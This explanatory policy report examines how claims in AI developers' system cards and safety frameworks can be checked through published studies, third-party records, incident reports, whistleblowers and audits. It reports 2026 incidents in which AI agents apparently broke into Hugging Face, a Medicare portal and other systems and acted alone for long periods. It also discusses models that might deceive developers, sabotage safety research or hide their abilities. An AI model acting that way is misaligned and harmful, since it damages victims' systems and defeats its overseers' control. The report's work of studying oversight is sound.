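A knowing falsehood is the hardest fault to prove, because someone has to show both that the statement was false and that the developer knew it. Outside testing might show that the statement was false, but evidence of what the developer knew is in test logs, internal messages and the memories of staff. The developer's knowledge matters legally because the state laws excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

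Vague wording also protects a company from the more serious charges, because nobody can prove "acceptable" false. A lawyer reviewing a draft card has reason to prefer "acceptable" to "61%" even if the company has nothing to hide.

Precise figures can be false too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Volkswagen's published figures were precise, but a buyer could not have detected the manipulation by studying them.

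### How many claims a reader can check

Two papers at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, tried to measure how checkable AI disclosures are. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with it. Under a six-part scoring scheme, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat it.

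Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Even if it were random, the actual share of claims that a reader can check could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The other 79% of claims in the sample could all be true, but a reader would have no way to find out.

The second paper, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. About 38% were well supported, 20% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. These figures look better than Chaudhury's, but readers may not be able to verify a well-supported claim directly, and many model cards on Hugging Face come from developers far from the frontier.

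The system cards rely on definitions in the companies' safety frameworks, which are also vague. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so a company can point to any judgement it disputes.

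Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" where a commitment would matter most, for example on pausing development.

How much to read into the low scores is debatable. The criteria come from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a terse document would do badly. A more telling result is that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Each of those practices is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue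 that they are impractical.

Vagueness is the most common complaint in this literature, but it may not be the most common fault. All three studies used only published documents, so they could identify vague wording and missing details but not lies.

### Reporting standards

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests that consist of questions about chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria. Under these, a developer should state which exact version of the model it tested, how it elicited the answers, how human experts did on the same questions, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a bad test.

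In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because few available were as detailed. All three reports predate the standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three authors then settled disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

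The 28 criteria include pairs of alternatives, and counting each pair once leaves 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

Two of the gaps affected what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so the reader learned that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version of the questions, so that comparison is rough.)

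In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden a real gain. OpenAI had not misreported anything. It had named the version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

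A score can also depend on choices that look like technical details, such as how to count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake unwillingness to answer for inability. The published charts apparently don't do this, since OpenAI attributes a dip in one older model's score to its refusing 30% of the questions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, found the same rule in the card for the later GPT-6 Astra. She considers the rule defensible but objects that the card does not present it as a choice about which error to prefer. A company that counted refusals as failures could honestly report a much lower score for the same model.

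A developer could meet all of STREAM's criteria and still report a false number, but the number would be specific enough for a later test to contradict.

### One system card, claim by claim

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests asking of any claim about an AI system what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is a good document to try these questions on because it is recent and fairly candid. The last row of the table comes from the product announcement, for comparison.

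| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Outside confirmation | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones | Its own tests and a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | None cited in the summary | Very little, because safeguards restrict this kind of work |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Its own tests and internal measures of pace | Partial, from METR | The model's research skills, but not Anthropic's pace |
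| The risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model is low | Its Risk Report of August 2026 | None from METR, which did not assess alignment | Some behaviour, but not whether the risk is "low" |
| It equals or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card | Its own tests | None cited in the summary | Very little, because most cyber requests go to an older model |
| Without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | Its own tests | None cited in the summary | Only the product with its safeguards on |
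| It costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work | Its own measurements | Not needed | All of it, for a customer with both models |

Anthropic writes that external testing of the model's AI research abilities was "consistent with" its own conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) reports that it was unpaid, had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

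METR adds that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work is evidence about the model's research ability, but not outside confirmation of the threshold finding. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but without METR's caveat a reader could mistake it for such confirmation.

The cyber claim covers only the tests "we report in this system card", so it could be true regardless of the results of any tests that Anthropic ran but left out. Outsiders can't easily test the model themselves, because Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Someone who bought access to measure the new model's hacking ability would mostly be measuring the old one's. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals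 broader access, but it would decide who qualifies.

Customers can check a model's price and coding ability, but they mostly can't check the claims about its dangers. This is a side effect of the safeguards that make the model safer to sell, which also make it harder to find out how dangerous it would be without them.

Anthropic disclosed in the card that the model refused malicious requests less often than the others, though it didn't have to. A company trying to look good would probably have left this out. Including it is some evidence of good faith, but it can't confirm the card's favourable claims.

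Anthropic has corrected honest mistakes in earlier system cards. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. A correction explained that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test questions, though not on the semi-private questions behind the reported scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a limit of one million tokens for a test that had no token limit, and the company corrected this six days after release. Both original statements were specific and looked normal, and it is hard to see how a reader could have caught either mistake.

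### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI takes on extra duties for models that reach the High level, and more for those that reach Critical. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity soon. On 5 February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as the first to cross that threshold.

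OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one, a set of attacks on imitation networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate set run by Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but was applying the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that capability out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

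Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating calls for several kinds of safeguard, including protection against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily in-house. The concern is that the model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated both its own framework and SB 53.

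OpenAI had answered in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

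Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's November forecast supports that last point, because it shows the company expected to reach the threshold.

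OpenAI's position is weakest in how it handled uncertainty. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it acknowledges in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. The same card describes the network-attack results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The improved autonomy may still fall well short of what OpenAI had in mind, but if the company had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have applied the safeguards.

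In OpenAI's favour, it published the note itself on the day of release, which a company hiding a breach would be unlikely to do. It had also been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months and took the results as a sign of low misalignment. However, it conceded that the monitoring ran after the fact and was not an adequate safeguard.

A company that writes its own commitments can also explain afterwards what they meant, which gives it much control over what counts as breaking them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law remains unclear on what counts as one. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the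 public could not tell whether anyone with legal powers was investigating the charge.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that models which had acted alone over a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about that model. But if the newer models did act alone for as long as reported, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying they lacked long-range autonomy.

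A second argument about wording began at the same time. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. One route to that level requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", but Johnston conceded it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack would qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this but promised a technical report after its review.

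More specific commitments are easier to enforce, but companies can still dispute whether they apply. In its August 2025 framework, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Because the commitment contained a number, anyone could see the conflict, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered.

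A company can also avoid the problem by promising less. Gallagher describes the separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53 as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, so this account comes from one side of these disputes. The incentive is still plausible, because a law that punishes companies for breaking detailed promises gives them a reason to make vague ones.

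### Whether publication is enough

The argument for a disclosure law without audits is roughly that if developers must publish what they know, academics, rivals and journalists will test the claims, and customers, investors or the authorities will punish the false ones. The state would then not need its own inspectors. For this to work, the claims must be specific enough to be wrong, outsiders must be able to test them, and someone who learns that a claim is false must be able and willing to act.

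Publication has helped on each count. SecureBio's retest of o3 revealed a gain in capability, and Reed and colleagues could interpret the result because OpenAI had named the version of the test it used. The Midas Project made its charge within five days of a release by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, and there would have been no dispute if OpenAI had kept either one private.

The argument still fails for dangerous capabilities, mainly because outsiders can't test them. Clearer writing of the kind STREAM describes could fix much of the vagueness. But even if the Opus 5.5 system card were perfectly specific, a reader trying to repeat the biology and cyber tests would run into the model's safeguards. SecureBio could do its retest because it owned the questions and had access to the model, and few outsiders have both.

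The power to act on a failure is also limited. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, critics made an accusation but could not obtain the test results that might have settled it. The Attorney General can go to court, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before the model goes on sale.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in proposals to make companies disclose their training data. Often the required disclosures don't match the stated goals, nobody enforces the requirements, or the published information doesn't change what companies do or what the public understands. A law on capability reports could fail in the same ways.

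Missing answers are also a problem for outsiders who grade companies on published material. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero could mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security and sensibly doesn't describe it in public.

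### What developers have reason to withhold

Security is the best reason for confidentiality. Publishing questions and answers about failed virology experiments would help people troubleshoot their own. Later models could also be trained on the questions and then score well from memory. A full description of a company's safeguards would help people get around them. OpenAI gives this reason for publishing only a summary of its internal report on the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix in the first Risk Report it published under version 3 of its safety policy.

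Trade secrets are a weaker but valid reason to withhold details. Information about training and elicitation can be valuable to rivals, and companies worry about being copied. For example, Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 has a feature meant to make it harder for others to extract its capabilities by distillation.

Neither reason covers everything that developers leave out. A poisoner would not benefit from knowing how many questions a test had, how human experts scored, which version of the model was tested or when the developer chose the cutoff. Developers can usually publish one example question even from a secret test, with the dangerous parts removed, as Reed and colleagues suggest and OpenAI has done in the past. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) add in *Don’t Trust the Process* that companies usually justify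 limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and that these limits make it easier to misrepresent a system.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the card. This answers the security objection fairly well, though each additional party that holds the details could leak them. The reader then has to trust the third party and needs to know how much it saw. METR's note on Opus 5.5 is more useful for this purpose than an unqualified endorsement would have been, because it discloses that METR had ten days of access and that Anthropic could edit the text.

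## Checking a disclosure against records that others hold

A regulator can start by comparing a developer's report with information from someone who did not write it. This is much easier than an evaluation by an outside group such as METR, which requires access to the model, the developer's cooperation and days or weeks of work. Tax agencies have made such comparisons for decades, using what they call third-party reporting. Employers report each worker's wages, banks report each saver's interest, and a computer compares these figures with the person's tax return. Officials only need to step in when the figures differ, so an agency that audits a small fraction of returns can still check nearly all wages.

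### Tax evasion in Denmark and the United States

The best evidence on how much this helps comes from an experiment with the Danish tax agency, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, the agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

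The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported to the tax agency, and roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported. They had no effect on the income that third parties reported, presumably because people already declared almost all of it.

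So Danes seem to comply mostly because they are unable to cheat. But the researchers could not randomly assign which income had a third-party report. Much of the income without one comes from self-employment, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. The 0.3% is also probably a little low, because an auditor comparing a return with the employer's figures would not easily notice cash the employer paid off the books.

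The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives similar figures in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). People misreport 1% of wages and similar income, which employers report to the IRS and deduct tax from. They misreport 6% of income that others report without deducting tax, such as interest and dividends, and 55% of income with little or no outside reporting, such as the profits of a one-person business. This last category accounted for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that Americans did not pay voluntarily and on time.

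These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so they are older than the publication date suggests. For later projections, the IRS assumes that people's behaviour has not changed since, as its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains. The agency also adjusts the rates for evasion that its auditors probably missed, so they depend partly on a statistical model. An update was due in autumn 2025. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson, formerly the agency's chief data officer, complains that it has not appeared. The 2022 figures were still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

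Employers are unusually good sources on wages. They know what they pay, and they have little reason to understate it because wages reduce their taxable profit. A large employer could still agree with its staff to hide some of their pay, but it would have to trust hundreds of people to keep quiet.

Checking against outside records may also lead people to shift their misreporting to whatever the records don't cover. In Ecuador, the tax agency told some firms that their declared revenue was lower than other records indicated. The economists Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found that firms that amended their returns declared more revenue. But these firms also raised their declared costs, which were harder for the agency to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the agency collected very little extra tax.

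### Factory reports and air monitors

Pollution is a closer comparison with AI in one respect, because no third party holds the exact figure that the polluter reports. American factories must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and they often estimate the amounts instead of measuring them. The Environmental Protection Agency separately measures the concentration of some of these chemicals in the air.

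Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reported emissions with monitor readings in a 2006 study. Factories had reported large falls in their emissions, but the monitors did not always show a similar fall in concentrations. They also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, and invented numbers often depart from this pattern. For lead and nitric acid, which are heavily regulated, the first digits in the factories' reports did not follow the pattern the researchers expected from the monitor readings.

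This is good evidence that some of the reports were wrong, but it can't show whether anyone lied, because careless estimates could also produce odd digits. A monitor also picks up emissions from every source upwind, including traffic and factories too small to report, so a high reading doesn't identify the factory responsible, and an inspector would still have to visit.

### Who could report on an AI developer

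Several parties hold records that a regulator could compare with a developer's disclosure. Most of them know much less about the model's capabilities than about related matters, such as the computers that trained it or any damage it has done.

| Source | What a regulator could confirm | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, chip sellers, electricity suppliers | That a developer had enough computing for a large training run, and roughly when | What the run produced, or what the model can do |
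| Evaluation contractors | Which version they tested, when, and how it scored | Abilities they did not test or failed to bring out |
| Business customers | How the model behaves in their own products | Dangerous abilities that safeguards block |
| Victims of incidents | That an intrusion or injury happened, and when | Often which model was responsible, and what else it can do |
| Employees | What internal tests found and what managers knew | Abilities that nobody at the company tested |

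A training run above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide because of its size. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. The run would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Newer chips would reduce that number, but the chip seller, the data centre owner and the electricity company would still have records of very large sales or usage.

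These computing records could help a regulator identify which developers should report, without guessing from public estimates. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Yet Anthropic had written a document specifically to satisfy SB 53, which suggests it thought the law applied to it.

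However, the records only put an upper limit on what a developer could have trained. The developer could have used the same 29,000 chips for those 100 days to answer customers' questions or to train ten smaller models. A developer could also split a training run between suppliers so that each saw only part of it. Cloud companies are also less neutral than employers. Google develops frontier models on its own computers, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so each might lose money by reporting something embarrassing.

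Two proposals would make computing records more informative. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. These reports would have been much like an employer's wage report, since the cloud company would have written them rather than the customer. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that chips could store small fingerprints of a model's weights at intervals during training. The developer would later give its training records to an inspector, who could rerun short stretches to check whether the fingerprints matched.

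Shavit's scheme could establish which training run produced each model, and so show whether a developer had kept a stronger model to itself. Someone would still have to test that model to learn whether it could help with a biological weapon. If regulators could check computing but not capabilities, they would also risk repeating what happened in Ecuador, because a developer with something to hide could report its computing accurately and understate its model's dangerous capabilities.

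Evaluation contractors hold the records closest to what a regulator wants. In the invented example, if an outside firm had run the laboratory questions and recorded 79%, its file would contradict a card that gave 61% for the same test. The three state laws don't require contractors to send their scores to an authority, so the developer normally decides what the public learns of them. Requiring contractors to send their scores to the authority and the developer at the same time would add little work and make it risky for the developer to leave out a bad result. Developers might respond by hiring fewer outside testers, so the rule would work better if they were also required to use some.

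Customers are numerous but see less. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can notice that the model has changed or does something its documentation rules out. The AI Act calls such companies downstream providers, and Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them, as well as a separate tool for complaints. Customers will probably use these mostly to report missing documentation and commercial problems, because safeguards hide most of a model's dangerous abilities from them.

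### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

An organisation that has suffered a break-in has its own server logs and can report what happened without the developer's permission. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. But the law's narrow definition of such an incident applies to the public's reports too, so a break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody may well not qualify.

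Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, so for at least four days the public knew about an incident that OpenAI could not have reported as its own. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved.

The delay shows that a duty to report works only as well as the developer's monitoring. Under SB 53, the 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident start when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything, because OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in to its agents. Hugging Face could establish that someone had broken in, but it took OpenAI's investigation to link the break-in to those agents.

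In a second case, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and months passed before the Australian government learned of it. The case is a reason not to rely on victims to detect incidents, since the government had evidently not worked out from its own systems what had happened. An agent that logs in and breaks nothing can look like an ordinary user. Reporting rules also leave a gap between countries, because SB 53 directs incident reports to a Californian office and does not require a developer to tell a foreign victim. But the length of the delay alone does not show how much of it was concealment, because the developer could not have warned Australia before noticing the access itself.

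In September, after press reports, Google confirmed an incident from May, so the public waited at least three months. This shows that the public could not rely on Google to announce the incident promptly. It is weaker evidence that Google failed to report it to the authorities. Incident reports are confidential, so Google might have told a regulator in May without anyone outside knowing. It might also have judged that the incident did not meet any legal definition, or it might have found out late.

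Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Anthropic itself announced the three break-ins by its models on 30 July, although some of the tests involved dated back to April. So developers do sometimes report embarrassing incidents, but not necessarily soon after they happen.

All these cases eventually came to light, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many did not. A regulator with separate reports from developers and victims could make a rough estimate using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, victims report 15, and 10 of these are on both lists. Developers have reported 10 of the victims' 15 incidents, or two-thirds. If they report two-thirds of all incidents, the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two lists together contain only 25 different incidents, so about five are missing from both.

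The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for AI, because a destructive attack will probably end up on both lists and a quiet one on neither. The true number missing would then be higher than five. Even so, the estimate would be more useful than a count of developers' reports, which could be low either because there were few incidents or because developers missed most of them.

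### Employees and the protection they get in California

Employees may know things that outsiders' records don't show, such as whether the logs gave 85% when the card gave 61%, and whether whoever wrote the card had seen the logs. They also have much to lose by speaking out. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff stood to lose all their equity in the company if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to a December 2025 San Francisco Public Press investigation of SB 53's protections.

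California's general labour law bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it happened. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 makes this rule much more valuable, because it is now a violation for a developer to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to file an incident report or fail to follow its safety framework. An engineer who knew that someone had changed 85% to 61% could therefore report it with protection, whatever the engineer's job.

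If nobody has broken the law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

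This matters most when people honestly disagree about testing. Suppose the engineer believes the elicitation was so poor that 61% means very little, but their managers sincerely disagree. The card may then be lawful under the good-faith exemption. The engineer would have to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe the model posed a catastrophic risk in the law's sense. Someone who merely thought the tests should be better would struggle to meet that standard.

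Critics argue that these protections cover too few people. Early drafts of the bill included board members, corporate officers and contractors, and the governor's expert group had recommended including contractors. Amendments in early September 2025 removed all three groups, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards even when nobody has broken a law.

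Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that AI companies worried about their trade secrets, and that wider protection would let more people misuse it against them. This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but it is a weaker argument for denying protection to contractors who report to the state, since covered employees' reports are already exempt from public-records requests.

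According to the Institute, the general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation, and SB 53 itself protects warnings of danger. The newspaper therefore overstates the problem when it describes the law as protecting only employees in narrow safety roles, and mostly after harm has occurred. Its criticism about contractors is better supported and matters more for verification. Companies often use contractors to test for dangerous capabilities, so the people whose records could best contradict a system card may have no protection if they reveal them. The Institute adds that outside evaluation firms have no protection either, even if they help a government investigation. A contractor who had worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that.

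Legal protections for whistleblowers may also be weak in practice. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. A dismissed employee can sue, and the employer then bears much of the burden of proof. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's caveats and unclear remedies would make such cases long and expensive.

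SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates to its board. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore lose their job if their identity came out, and have no claim under that part of the law. An employee can instead contact the Attorney General or a federal authority, but the Institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law.

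New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers contractors and does not require a danger to more than 50 people. In Europe, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, has a whistleblower tool for reporting model providers. EU whistleblower law is broader than California's and extends to contractors and family members. But it would do little for an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian employment contract, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work there.

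Even a well-protected employee can report only what the company has found out. If nobody there tested the model with a search tool, no employee can report that it would have scored 79% with one.

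## How an audit tests a capability claim

An auditor, unlike an employee, can run tests that nobody at the company ran. The invented system card's sentence "The model does not reach our biological-weapons threshold" is hard to audit because it claims that a capability is absent. An auditor could disprove the claim with one good demonstration of that capability, but could not fully prove it with any number of failed attempts to elicit it.

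### From the claim to the evidence

An auditor first has to restate the claim so that a test could show it to be false. The developer's threshold is a model that would enable a biology graduate to produce a known pathogen. The auditor and the developer need to settle which pathogens count, whether the graduate can search the web, how many attempts they get, and whether the model's refusals are switched on. They should also agree before testing on a result that would overturn the claim, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss an awkward score once the results are in.

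The auditor must then establish which model the claim is about. A developer usually has many versions, including snapshots from different stages of training, variants for particular customers and research models that outsiders never use. The same weights can also behave differently depending on their instructions, tools or filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for wrongly treating one part of a company as a guide to the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

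Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. In a simple version, the auditor would send the same few thousand prompts to both and compare how often each answer comes up. A clear difference would need explaining, but it might have an innocent cause, such as a filter on the public product or the kind of rerouting that sends most cyber requests for Opus 5.5 to an older model.

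The auditor next examines the developer's own tests and logs, reading the questions, the instructions and the model's raw answers to check for questions that were in the training data, answers cut off by a length limit, and runs missing from the card. An auditor who reads only a sample could easily miss the unreported run in which the model had a search tool and scored 79%. If the developer has 40 runs on file and the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance of missing that run is 75%.

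A full list of runs and scores would be better, and the auditor could compare it with records of computing use. But a test of a few hundred questions uses so little computing that it might not stand out in those records.

### Repeating the developer's test and trying another

The auditor can now rerun some of the developer's tests with the same questions and settings. A score close to 61% would confirm that the developer had reported the result correctly. It would not show that the test was any good, since the questions might have little to do with real laboratory work.

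To test a capability claim by another method, an auditor might write unpublished questions, use different prompts and tools, or have specialists spend a week trying to get dangerous help from the model. SecureBio did this kind of check when it retested o3 with harder virology questions.

An auditor needs to do both, because neither result means much alone. The table assumes that the two tests are equally difficult, which the auditor could check by giving both to human experts.

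| Developer's test, repeated | Auditor's own test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 62% | The developer reported correctly, and a different method supports the result |
| 61% | 79% | The developer reported correctly, but its test understated the model's ability |
| 85% | 84% | The 61% in the card is wrong, through error or intent |
| 61% | 45% | The auditor's elicitation was probably weaker than the developer's |

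The last row is a reason not to be reassured by a low score from an outside auditor. An auditor with three weeks and an unfamiliar model may well elicit less capability from it than the people who built it.

Few outside evaluators can make this comparison. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only the same access as ordinary users. An evaluator with that access can run its own tests, but it can't see the developer's logs or reliably repeat tests the developer hasn't fully described.

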